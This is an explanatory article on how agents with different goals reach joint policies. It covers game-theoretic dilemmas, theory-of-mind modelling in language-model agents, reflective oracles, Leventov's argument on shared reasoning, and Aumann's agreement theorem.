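# How agents with different goals align through models of one another and logical cooperation

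## What does it mean for agents with different goals to be aligned?

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers, whether a person, a program or an institution. Two agents seldom want exactly the same thing, but they often settle on a joint course of action. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have investigated how this happens since the mid-twentieth century. Computer scientists began studying the question in the 1980s, with programs as the agents. The answer depends largely on whether each agent has a good model of what the other wants and will do.

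*Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market that the AI company Anthropic ran at the end of 2025, in which copies of its language model Claude traded the belongings of 69 employees, with no human intervention once the haggling began. One seller's agent asked 75 dollars for a ten-year-old folding bicycle in need of repair. The buyer's agent offered 55, and they agreed on 65. The agents still had different goals, since a higher price was better for the seller and a lower one for the buyer, but they came to share a joint policy, a plan for what every agent in the situation will do. Under this policy, the seller hands over the bicycle and the buyer pays 65 dollars. Both people prefer this to no sale, as far as their agents could tell from an interview of under ten minutes.

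### Three senses of the word

Agents can be aligned by having the same goals, which requires identical preferences rather than merely symmetric ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, makes this distinction. Two runners who both want the only gold medal have symmetric preferences, but they are rivals. Relay partners who win or lose together have closer to identical preferences, though they may still disagree over who runs the last leg. The survey notes that people rarely have identical preferences, while designers can quite easily give them to programs.

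In AI research, "alignment" usually means a relation between a system and its principal, the person it acts for. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call achieving this the vertical problem. When it is solved, system and principal have a pure common interest. They distinguish it from the horizontal problem between several principals, where they take each principal's preferences as given. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. The two agents in the bicycle sale, for example, may have disagreed about the price because each served its principal faithfully.

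A weaker condition is that the agents' plans do not interfere with each other. Two housemates who cook at six and at eight have compatible plans, even if neither cares about the other's dinner. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) measures something close to this. It defines misalignment in a given problem area as the probability that a random pair of agents holds incompatible goals. If 60% of a large population want a road closed to cars and 40% want it open, that probability is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The measure also allows for degrees of conflict, but it compares the agents' goals, not whether they find a way to resolve the conflict. By this standard, the bicycle's buyer and seller were somewhat misaligned, and the sale did not change that.

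The buyer and seller did accept the same joint policy. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) gave an early formal treatment of this kind of agreement in *Deals Among Rational Agents*. They criticised the "benevolent agent assumption", made by nearly everyone then working on groups of programs, that agents have identical or non-conflicting goals. In their framework, each agent names the set of joint moves it is willing to accept, and a deal is a joint move that appears in every agent's set. An agent that accepts one payoff must also accept any higher one. Suppose the seller would accept any price from 50 dollars up and the buyer would pay anything up to 80. Every price between 50 and 80 is then a possible deal, and they still need some way to choose one.

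This third condition is goal alignment, in which the agents' aims lead them to a joint course of action that each accepts, even if their aims differ. Agents usually have some room for it. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that two players with two actions each can face, counting only how each player ranks the outcomes. The great majority contain some common interest. The catalogue doesn't measure how often each kind of game occurs in real life, but Dafoe and colleagues think pure conflict is fairly rare there too.

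### An incentive to defect: the Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoffs. A player's payoffs are numbers, one for every combination of actions, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. They reflect everything the player cares about, which can include the welfare of others.

The most famous game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two arrested robbers, each of whom can confess or stay silent. The robbers cooperate by staying silent, which hurts the prosecutor's case, so cooperation between two parties can be bad for a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives a gentler story with the same structure, which fits agents with different goals better. Bill owns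 a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Each values the cap they already have at 1, the cap they would prefer at 3, both caps together at 5 and no cap at 0. Handing over is cooperating (C) and keeping is defecting (D), and Bill's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rose: C | Rose: D |
|---|---|---|
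| **Bill: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Bill: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 5 by keeping his and 3 by giving it up. If she keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping his and 0 by giving it up. Keeping the cap (defection) is better for him whatever she does, so it strictly dominates giving it up (cooperation). The same holds for Rose, so both keep their caps and get 1 each.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Either player would drop from 1 to 0 by switching to cooperation. It is the only equilibrium here, because either player can gain by defecting from mutual cooperation, going from 3 to 5, and a lone cooperator can gain by defecting too, going from 0 to 1. Yet moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and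 none worse off. An outcome that allows no such improvement is Pareto optimal, and every cell except mutual defection qualifies. Pareto optimality is a weak standard, though, since even the cell where Bill gets both caps meets it, because any change would make him worse off.

The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. But when the players meet repeatedly, these values make steady cooperation better for both, because it gives each player 3 per round, while taking turns at exploiting each other would give each an average of 2.5.

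The argument for defecting uses only a player's own payoffs, so Bill does not need to predict what Rose will do, and predicting it better does not help. Even if he becomes certain that she will hand over her cap, he still compares a payoff of 5 with one of 3. An accurate model of the other agent can even prevent cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells a case of David Hume's in which two farmers, whose corn ripens at different times, each need the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later foresees that her neighbour will have nothing more to gain from her once she has helped him, so she does not help. He does not help her either, and part of each crop rots in the field.

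Rosenschein and Genesereth get their agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent offers two outcomes, one in which it defects alone and one in which both cooperate. Neither offers to be the lone cooperator, so mutual cooperation is the only outcome on both lists. They conclude that with communication "there is no dilemma". But in their framework, agents must carry out a deal once they have made it. The result depends on this requirement, because without it Bill can agree to the exchange and still keep his cap.

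### A missing convention: left or right

Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Neither cares which side to take, as long as both keep left or both keep right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two drivers who approach each other and must each choose a side of the road are playing a pure coordination game. Their interests coincide completely and neither gains by defecting, but they can still collide. Both keeping left and both keeping right are Nash equilibria, and neither is better than the other. The payoffs therefore give the drivers no reason to choose one side, and if each picks at random, they fail to coordinate half the time.

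Drivers who have not settled on a side of the road lack a convention, a pattern of expectations that sustains itself because each person does best to follow it if the others do. Each driver should keep left if the other will, but what the other will do depends on what he expects the first to do, and so on. Common knowledge settles this regress. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late while each thinks she is the only one who knows. If one student says so aloud, it becomes common knowledge. People probably manage with less, and Dafoe and colleagues suggest that two or three levels may be enough in practice.

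The drivers could also solve their problem by talking. One would announce a side and the other would follow, and neither would have a reason to lie. But talking requires common ground, which is the knowledge, language and conventions that the parties believe they share. A flash of the headlights, for example, means "after you" to some drivers and "I'm coming through" to others. As Dafoe and colleagues note, a signal means nothing without any common ground, and more complex messages need more of it.

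*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, on different driving rules. One copy learned American rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned Indian rules, under which cars pull left. A separate vision model described each road scene to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The researchers built in this conflict, so the failure rate doesn't estimate how often such conflicts would occur on real roads. The experiment shows that two agents can share a goal and each follow its own rules competently, yet still block an emergency vehicle.

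### Disputed terms: Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma produces a version of this game. A driver who swerves alone now gets 1, and both drivers get 0 if neither swerves.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither action dominates any more, because a driver does best to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight. In two of the equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one where they go straight. In a third, both choose at random and swerve one time in three. They then crash in four encounters out of nine and average about 1.67 each, well below the 3 each would get if both swerved.

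Both drivers want an agreement but disagree about which one. Talking helps less here than on the narrow road, because a driver who hears "I'm going straight" has reason to pretend not to hear. A credible commitment works better, because a driver who sees that the other cannot turn the wheel does best to swerve. But if both drivers commit, they crash. Rosenschein and Genesereth found the same problem when agents make offers. An agent that expects the other to accept a poor deal does best to offer only its own favourite outcome, and if both agents reason this way, they reach no deal.

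The bicycle sale had this structure as well. In another run of Anthropic's market, with the same buyer and seller, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, represented the seller, and the bicycle sold for 38 dollars instead of 65. Both sides still made a deal, but the buyer got more of the benefit at the lower price. The gap was unusually wide. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Anthropic estimates that the stronger model got sellers 2.68 dollars more on average.

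### Not knowing what the other wants

All of this assumes that the players know which game they are playing. Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ only in how a player ranks the two worst outcomes, and other players can't see that ranking. Suppose Ann has the Chicken payoffs, assumes that Ben has them too, and goes straight because she expects him to swerve. If Ben actually has the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, he prefers a crash to being the only one who swerves, and he goes straight whatever she does. Ann gets 0, but she would have gotten 1 by swerving.

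She needed theory of mind, which is an agent's model of another agent's goals and beliefs. Its order is the number of nested mental states. "He hates giving way" is a first-order thought, and "he thinks that I expect him to give way" is second-order.

Sometimes agents fail to coordinate only because one doesn't know what the other wants. Dafoe and colleagues describe two researchers choosing between two problems to work on. One strictly prefers a particular problem and would welcome a partner. The other is happy with either, as long as they work on it together. If the flexible researcher doesn't know her colleague's preference, she may pick the other problem, which leaves both worse off. Once she knows it, she can predict her colleague's choice and match it.

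### What each obstacle calls for

An agent that doesn't know what another agent wants can build a better model of it by watching it or asking it. Agents that lack a convention can communicate if they have common ground, but need some substitute if they don't. Forming beliefs or choosing actions in the same way can also help, because each agent can then work out the other's conclusion by reaching its own.

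The incentive to defect is a harder problem, because predicting what the other agent will do doesn't remove it. Each agent's cooperation has to depend on the other's. Repeated play can create this dependence, since an agent that defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow, and agents can learn this from experience. For programs that meet only once but can read each other's source code, cooperation can be a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium among the programs themselves. In one form of this, the logical handshake, each agent cooperates because it has established that the other will. Real agents seldom see that much of one another. As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, they may know little more than that they come from the same company or model family. It therefore matters how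 far transparency can fall before cooperation fails. Agents that can observe nothing of each other may still cooperate through superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that others who reason alike will make the same choice.

When agents disagree about terms, they need a way to choose one joint policy from the many they would all accept. They can bargain, or they can use a social choice rule, which ranks outcomes by how good they are for the group. They can also disagree about which rule to use.

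## How does an agent model another agent's goals and beliefs?

Ann crashed because she assumed that Ben would rather swerve than crash. She could have learned otherwise by watching him drive. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be stubborn, and prefer a crash to being the only one who swerves, or cautious, and prefer swerving to a crash. She watches him meet two other cars on the same road, and he holds his course both times.

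### Working back from actions to goals

To learn from this, Ann needs some idea of how each kind of driver behaves. Say a stubborn driver holds his course 80% of the time and a cautious one 30%. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, multiplies each possibility's starting probability by how likely it made the observed actions. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

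P(stubborn | held course twice) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.32 / 0.365 ≈ 0.88

This changes Ann's best move from going straight to swerving. With her Chicken payoffs, she does better to swerve if the chance that Ben goes straight is above two thirds. She would have put that chance at 0.55 before watching him, and now she puts it at about 0.74.

An agent can infer another agent's goals and beliefs through what cognitive scientists call Bayesian inverse planning. As *AutoToM* (2025) describes it, the observer assumes that the other agent acts rationally, models how its goals and beliefs would lead to actions, and then uses that model to infer the goals and beliefs from the actions.

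The 80% and 30% have to come from somewhere. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) derives such figures from the cost of each action. If an agent has goal g and beliefs b, the probability that it takes action a is

P(a | b, g) = exp(−β × Q(b, a)) / Σ exp(−β × Q(b, a′))

Here Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal after starting with that action, and the sum is over all available actions. β measures how reliably the agent picks the action with the lowest Q. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always picks that action.

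### Mistakes that look like preferences

If Ann has the wrong value of β, she misreads Ben. Doubling β squares the odds of each action, so she would expect a stubborn driver to hold his course 94% of the time and a cautious one about 16%. The same two encounters would then make her 97% sure that Ben is stubborn. But suppose Ben is slow at the wheel, and would hold his course 70% of the time even if he wanted to avoid a crash. Ann should then be only 57% sure that he is stubborn. This matters when she decides whether to sound her horn, which a slow driver would welcome but a stubborn one would ignore.

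*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) points out that this kind of inference is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent finds rewarding by assuming that its actions are optimal given its beliefs. The method therefore treats every mistake the agent makes as evidence of what it prefers.

A wrong assumption about beliefs can be just as misleading. A woman opens the cupboard where she left the biscuits, unaware that her housemate has moved them and put rice there. If he forgets that she doesn't know this, he will conclude that she wants rice. He needs to infer her goal and her beliefs together. If he thinks she is equally likely to know or not know about the move, and he started with no idea which food she wanted, he learns nothing about which one she wants from seeing her open the cupboard.

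An observer's model can also leave out something that shapes the other agent's choices. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who share their dishes at a meal. A standard model would infer that each wanted to taste several dishes and that sharing was an efficient way to do it. People watching would also learn something about how close the two are, so the paper's model includes their relationship.

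Preferences and beliefs are hard to separate in bargaining too. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, studied a game in which people trade coloured chips that let them move across a board. In earlier experiments, players had often made more generous offers than they needed to. They might have enjoyed being generous, or wrongly expected the other player to refuse anything less. Varying the offers can distinguish these explanations. If an offer is so good that the other player is sure to accept, its value to the proposer depends only on her own preferences. If it is less attractive, its value also depends on how likely she thinks the other player is to accept. Ficici and Pfeffer proved that in their model no two combinations of preferences and beliefs produce the same behaviour over all possible offers, though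 an observer who has seen only a few offers may still confuse one combination with another. When they fitted the model to human play, they concluded that people's beliefs about each other were slightly wrong.

Sometimes the easiest way to fix a wrong model of an agent is for that agent to correct it. *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), describes SAMI, a program that introduces online students at Georgia Tech to one another. In one example, a student writes that he works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as his current location. When he objects, the program finds the faulty step, corrects the entry and tells him what it got wrong.

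### Keeping two points of view apart

To avoid the mistake with the biscuits, an agent has to store what the other believes separately from what it believes itself. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this. Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions that should bring about the observations they prefer and reduce their uncertainty. The agent has beliefs about its own position and the world, and separate beliefs about the other's position and what the other believes about the world. When it plans, it predicts the other's move from the other's point of view, then weighs its own options against each prediction. Earlier active-inference models of cooperation mostly relied on the agents having the same model of the situation, and some had them exchange messages, but this agent needs neither.

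They tested it on a three-by-three grid. In one task, two agents start in opposite corners and must swap places. Their shortest routes cross in the centre, where two agents without theory of mind collided and got stuck permanently. When one agent had theory of mind, it predicted the other would take the centre and went around. In the other task, both agents know about a single apple and start equally far from it. Without theory of mind, both headed for it and one got nothing. The agent with theory of mind left that apple to the other and found another elsewhere.

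Pitliya and colleagues report no averages over repeated runs, so these are demonstrations rather than measurements. They also told the agent the other's goals, so it never had to infer them. They gave theory of mind to only one agent in each pair, which avoids a problem that arises when both have it.

### Two people in a corridor

Two people meet in a corridor and block each other's way. If each expects the other to stay put, both step aside and still block each other. If each expects the other to step aside, both stay put. They get past only if one steps aside, expecting the other to stay put, and the other stays put, expecting the first to move.

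Game theorists describe such expectations with level-k reasoning. A level-0 agent doesn't consider how the other reasons. A level-1 agent chooses the best response to a level-0 agent, a level-2 agent to a level-1 agent, and so on. In the corridor, a level-0 person treats the other as an obstacle and steps aside. A level-1 person expects this and stays put. A level-2 person expects the other to stay put, so steps aside.

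Interactive partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) extend this kind of nesting to agents that act over time with incomplete information. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent can't see the true state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates the probabilities after every observation. An interactive POMDP also includes the other agent's beliefs in the state, and those may be beliefs about the first agent. Modellers usually limit the nesting to a fixed depth to keep the calculation manageable.

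Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested what happens when language-model agents reason to different depths. They call two agents' orders of theory of mind "aligned" if they are exactly one apart, because an agent of order k assumes that its partner has order k − 1. Two agents of the same order are therefore misaligned, as are agents of orders 0 and 2. For the orders they tested, which stopped at 2, two people in the corridor would get past each other exactly when their orders were aligned. This no longer holds at order 3, because a third-order person stays put and a zero-order person steps aside, so they would get past each other although their orders are three apart.

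Their simplest task is the corridor in another form. Two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds, and each gets 5 points whenever their choices differ. They start having made the same choice. In two grid games, each agent has to reach its own target without blocking the other. The last task comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. Every agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and each pairing played 30 times. The table shows the averages, where more points and fewer steps are better.

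| Orders | A-or-B game (points out of 75) | Grid game 1 (steps, limit 30) | Grid game 2 (steps, limit 30) | Overcooked (steps, limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

In the A-or-B game, two first-order agents did no better than two agents with no theory of mind. Each expected the other to switch, so neither did. The agents in this version could see only their partner's previous choice. When they could instead see a running count of all their partner's choices, some misaligned pairs occasionally scored because one agent switched and the other didn't, but no misaligned pair averaged more than 22 points.

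Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's order. It predicts what a partner of order 0, 1 or 2 would do next and responds to the prediction that has been right most often. Paired with partners of fixed order, it scored at least 70 of the 75 points. But two copies of it scored nothing together, because both kept making the same adjustments at the same time. A version that chooses among the three predictions at random, favouring those with a better record, averaged about 68 points when paired with a copy of itself.

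Adding theory of mind helped in these tasks only when the partners' orders were aligned, but these tasks depend heavily on that alignment. With three options instead of two and more random model output, one aligned pair averaged only 46.5 points, less than four of the five misaligned pairs did. Both agents received the same reward throughout, so the experiments don't test partners with different goals.

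*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) later tested the adaptive method on three Overcooked kitchens with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and found a much smaller benefit. The untrained model averaged 94.7 (higher is better), and the adaptive method averaged 98.9. But the model reached 98.7 without modelling its partner, by reasoning three times and taking the majority choice. When the researchers told it what its partner was about to do and why, it scored 117.7. Estimating the partner's order therefore gave less than a fifth of the improvement that came from knowing its intentions.

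Sivakumaran and colleagues' own method reached 106.7. They trained the model to predict its partner's reasoning as a short series of numerical vectors instead of a sentence, since a sentence tends to commit it to a single guess. The same training helped agents with different goals reach agreement, raising the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 62% to 71% when each party had private preferences. It also helped an opponent in a game about passing secret codes, where an agent trying to intercept the codes won 93.5% of the time, up from 87.4%.

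### A partner as complex as oneself

An agent that stops reasoning at a fixed depth models its partner as simpler than itself. If two agents both do this, at least one is wrong, and they coordinate only if the error happens not to matter. Without a cutoff, the reasoning may never end. If each agent predicts the other by running a copy of it, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither reaches a decision. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to guess which cup holds the poison by working out what his opponent thinks he thinks.

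A Bayesian agent avoids the simulation by listing policies the other agent might follow, giving each a probability, and updating the probabilities as it watches. But it can only settle on a policy that is on its list. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent called Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it to Bob with a letter from A to D. Each pair that trains together develops its own code, one of 24 ways to match the numbers to the letters, so a new Bob must work out which code Alice uses. When Bob had met only a few partners in training, a single all-purpose policy did about as well as inferring Alice's intentions and choosing a specialised policy to match. As the number of training partners grew, inference began to do better.

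Alice's code is simple, but an agent is harder to model when it is also a Bayesian with its own list of possible partners. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they assign positive probability to the policy that the other agent actually follows. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players with such beliefs converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium if they know the game, play it endlessly and respond optimally to their beliefs. In this equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy.

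Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent assumes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until its partner defects, and will then defect forever. The fixed round may never come. Given any beliefs about when that round is, the best response is another policy of the same type, so the policies each agent considers possible include the one the other follows. The agents eventually either cooperate forever or defect forever. Which outcome they reach depends on how much trust they started with, not on learning to predict each other.

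This result breaks if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. An agent that might be facing tit-for-tat can have reason to return to cooperating after a defection. None of the original policies does that, so the agent's best response is no longer on the list. Adding that response changes the best response again, and the problem can repeat. An agent that reasons over a set of policies usually has to be more powerful than any policy in the set, so its own policy is missing from its list and from the list of any partner like it.

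The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of policies that includes an agent's best responses to its beliefs about which of those policies the other agent follows. If each agent considers only one policy for the other, and those policies form a Nash equilibrium, the condition holds, but the agents have nothing to learn. The set of all possible policies contains every best response, but it is too large for an agent to give every policy a positive probability.

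### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's answer uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers questions a program may be unable to work out. A program can use a reflective oracle to check whether a given program, run on a given input, will output 1 with a probability above a chosen number p. The program being checked may also use the oracle, and may even be the one doing the checking.

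Such questions can produce a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the other one. Any definite answer would be false. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p, which is one half here. It gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time. The true probability is then exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong.

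An agent can use a reflective oracle to predict what another agent will do, even while the other agent is using the oracle to predict the first. The oracle's predictions stay correct when all the agents act on them. Leike and colleagues proved that the policies available to agents with such an oracle include every policy an ordinary program could follow, as well as the best responses to beliefs about all the available policies. Two equally powerful agents can therefore each include the other's policy among those they consider possible.

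The result is weaker if the agents don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give the example of two agents who each show one side of a penny. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always showing heads. It never tries this because it started out nearly certain that if it departed from its pattern, it would never win anything again. An agent can avoid this problem with Thompson sampling. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while and then picks again. The randomness makes it try things it would otherwise avoid. Agents that do this converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium even in a game they don't know.

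No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that get ever closer to the right answer, though no one can tell how close the current guess is. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later wrote that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it focused on unknown games. They supply the missing proof for known, repeated games, and their strategies are also limit-computable. Both papers show that agents can hold consistent beliefs about equally complex partners, but neither provides a practical method for an agent that has to act by a deadline.

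The agents must also all consult the same oracle. On the narrow road, "both keep left" and "both keep right" are each predictions that come true if both drivers believe them. One reflective oracle could predict left and another right, so drivers who consulted different oracles could still collide.

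## Does a shared way of reasoning bring goals into line?

Real agents have no reflective oracle to help them predict each other, but they can share a way of reasoning. In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, Roman Leventov (2023) argued that agents who reason the same way will end up with the same goals, and that trying to agree on goals without a shared way of reasoning is hopeless. He was writing about people and AI systems, but most of his argument applies to any two agents.

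### From shared methods to shared plans

Leventov starts from active inference, the theory behind Pitliya and colleagues' agents that swapped places on a grid. An active-inference agent has a generative model of how the world produces its observations and how its own actions would change them. Free energy measures how poorly the agent's beliefs fit this model and its observations. The agent can lower free energy by revising its beliefs to match its observations, or by acting to bring about the observations it prefers.

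Preferences take the form of probabilities in this theory. Suppose a woman leaving home gives staying dry a weight of 90% and getting wet a weight of 10%. She predicts a 95% chance of staying dry if she takes an umbrella and a 60% chance if she doesn't. The mismatch between her predictions q and her preferences p, summed over both outcomes, is

Σ q × ln(q / p)

This comes to about 0.02 with the umbrella and 0.31 without it, so she takes the umbrella. The full calculation also favours actions she would learn from.

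An agent compares whole plans, each made up of a sequence of actions and the states the agent expects them to lead to. The agent takes the first step of the best plan, then plans again. For Leventov, a goal is just one of those expected states, and the agent may drop it at any step. He concludes that alignment depends on the agents' generative models, which he divides into methodology, science and fact, though he admits that these overlap. Methodology is how an agent forms beliefs, reasons and deliberates about ethics. Science is its view of how the world works, from physics to rules of thumb about markets. Fact is its view of how things stand now, such as how much carbon dioxide is in the air.

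His argument then has four steps:

1. Agents that share a methodology can, in principle, come to agree on science.
2. Agents that share both can use them to agree on facts.
3. Agents that share all three should make the same predictions and plans, so their goals will match without further effort.
4. If agents differ on methodology and science, any agreement on goals will probably break down.

To illustrate the last step, Leventov imagines asking an AI system to make people happy. The system needs a theory of happiness and a way to tell who is happy. It also needs answers to ethical questions, such as whether other animals count and whether it would be better to merge people with machines. He thinks that if its answers differ from ours, the chance that we will like the result is "infinitesimal".

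People can agree on a goal in words and mean different things by it. Suppose two towns promise each other to keep their river healthy, but one judges this by the number of fish and the other by how clear the water is. The same policies satisfy both towns for years, so they don't discover that their goals differ until someone proposes a treatment that would clear the water but kill the fish.

But "futile" is too strong for agreements that are narrow and easy to check. The buyer and seller of the folding bicycle only needed a common understanding of what counts as a bicycle and 65 dollars. Leventov's warning applies best to broad goals that one agent will pursue on another's behalf in situations neither has foreseen.

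### Two copies and one charger

A commenter on Leventov's post objected that two copies of an agent, placed where there are only enough resources for one, would compete even though they share every method and belief. Leventov accepted this as "a valid caveat" and said he should have taken more account of game theory.

The argument fails when the copies have goals about themselves. Suppose they are robots with one charging point and only enough power to keep one of them running until morning. They agree on how batteries work, how much power is left and how many robots will be running tomorrow. Each plans to plug itself in. Their programs contain the same goal, "keep me running", but "me" refers to a different robot in each. Their preferences are symmetric rather than identical, like those of the two runners who both want the only gold medal.

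The argument's weak point is its claim that agents with the same methods and beliefs will make the same plans. In active inference, an agent's plan also depends on which outcomes it prefers. If a shared generative model includes the same preferences about who gets what, the agents want the same outcome by definition, so the claim is true but uninformative. Otherwise, agents can share the whole model and still want different things.

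Leventov counts ethics as part of methodology, but sharing an ethical principle doesn't necessarily align agents' goals. If two robots both believe in looking after themselves first, their shared principle sets them against each other. They need an impartial principle, such as one that gives each robot's survival equal weight. But that principle ranks the two outcomes equally, so it doesn't settle which robot should charge. If both reason identically, they may both plug in or both hold back, much as the two people in the corridor blocked each other. A coin toss would settle it, as long as the loser still accepts the principle after losing.

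In Pitliya and colleagues' apple task, too, the two agents without theory of mind chose the same apple because they planned in the same way from the same knowledge. Leventov later added that agents who share methodology and science usually still have to communicate and coordinate.

### What Aumann proved about beliefs

Leventov's steps about science and fact have better support than his step about plans. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. A prior is the probability a person gives an event before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards.

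Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. They agree that every card was equally likely, so they have a common prior. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows what kind of information the other gets.

The card is the 1. Ann knows that it is a 1 or a 2, so her probability is one half. Ben knows that it is a 1, 2 or 3, so his is one third. Ann can work out that Ben's answer is one third, because he would give that answer for either low card. Ben can work out that Ann's is one half, because she would give the same answer whether the card was low or high. So each knows the other's probability, but they still disagree.

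This example has the same structure as one of Aumann's. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two probabilities aren't common knowledge. As far as Ben knows, the card might be a 3. If it were, Ann would know only that the card was high, and she couldn't tell whether Ben's answer was one third (for a 3) or certainty (for a 4).

Now suppose Ben says "one third". Both know that the card isn't the 4, and each knows that the other knows. If it were a 3, Ann would now be sure of that, and her probability would fall to zero. When she says "one half" instead, Ben realises that the card must be a 1 or a 2, and his probability also rises to one half. They now agree, though neither has said what they saw.

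The proof is short. Let A be the event and P the set of possibilities that Ann and Ben commonly know they haven't ruled out. P consists of groups of possibilities that Ann can't tell apart. If it is common knowledge that her posterior is q₁, it must be q₁ in every one of these groups, so adding them up gives

p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P)

P also consists of groups that Ben can't tell apart, so p(A and P) = q₂ × p(P). Therefore q₁ = q₂.

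Aumann expected that people who kept exchanging posteriors would revise them until they agreed, and John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved this in 1982 for cases with finitely many possibilities. But people can agree on a probability without sharing all the relevant information they have. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, Ann sees one and Ben sees the other, and each gives the probability that the coins match. Both say "one half" whatever they see, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other. If they had told each other what they saw, both would have known whether the coins matched.

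### What the agreement depends on

Agents can share a method of reasoning without sharing a prior. Suppose Ann and Ben both use Bayes' rule to judge how likely a coin is to land heads. Ann starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, while Ben starts with the beliefs Ann would have after seeing eight heads in a row. They both see one toss land heads and one land tails. Ann now gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss and Ben gives it 83%, though neither has made a mistake. After 500 heads and 500 tails, Ann is still at 50% and Ben is at 50.4%. Their shared method brings their estimates together here only because they have seen so much of the same evidence.

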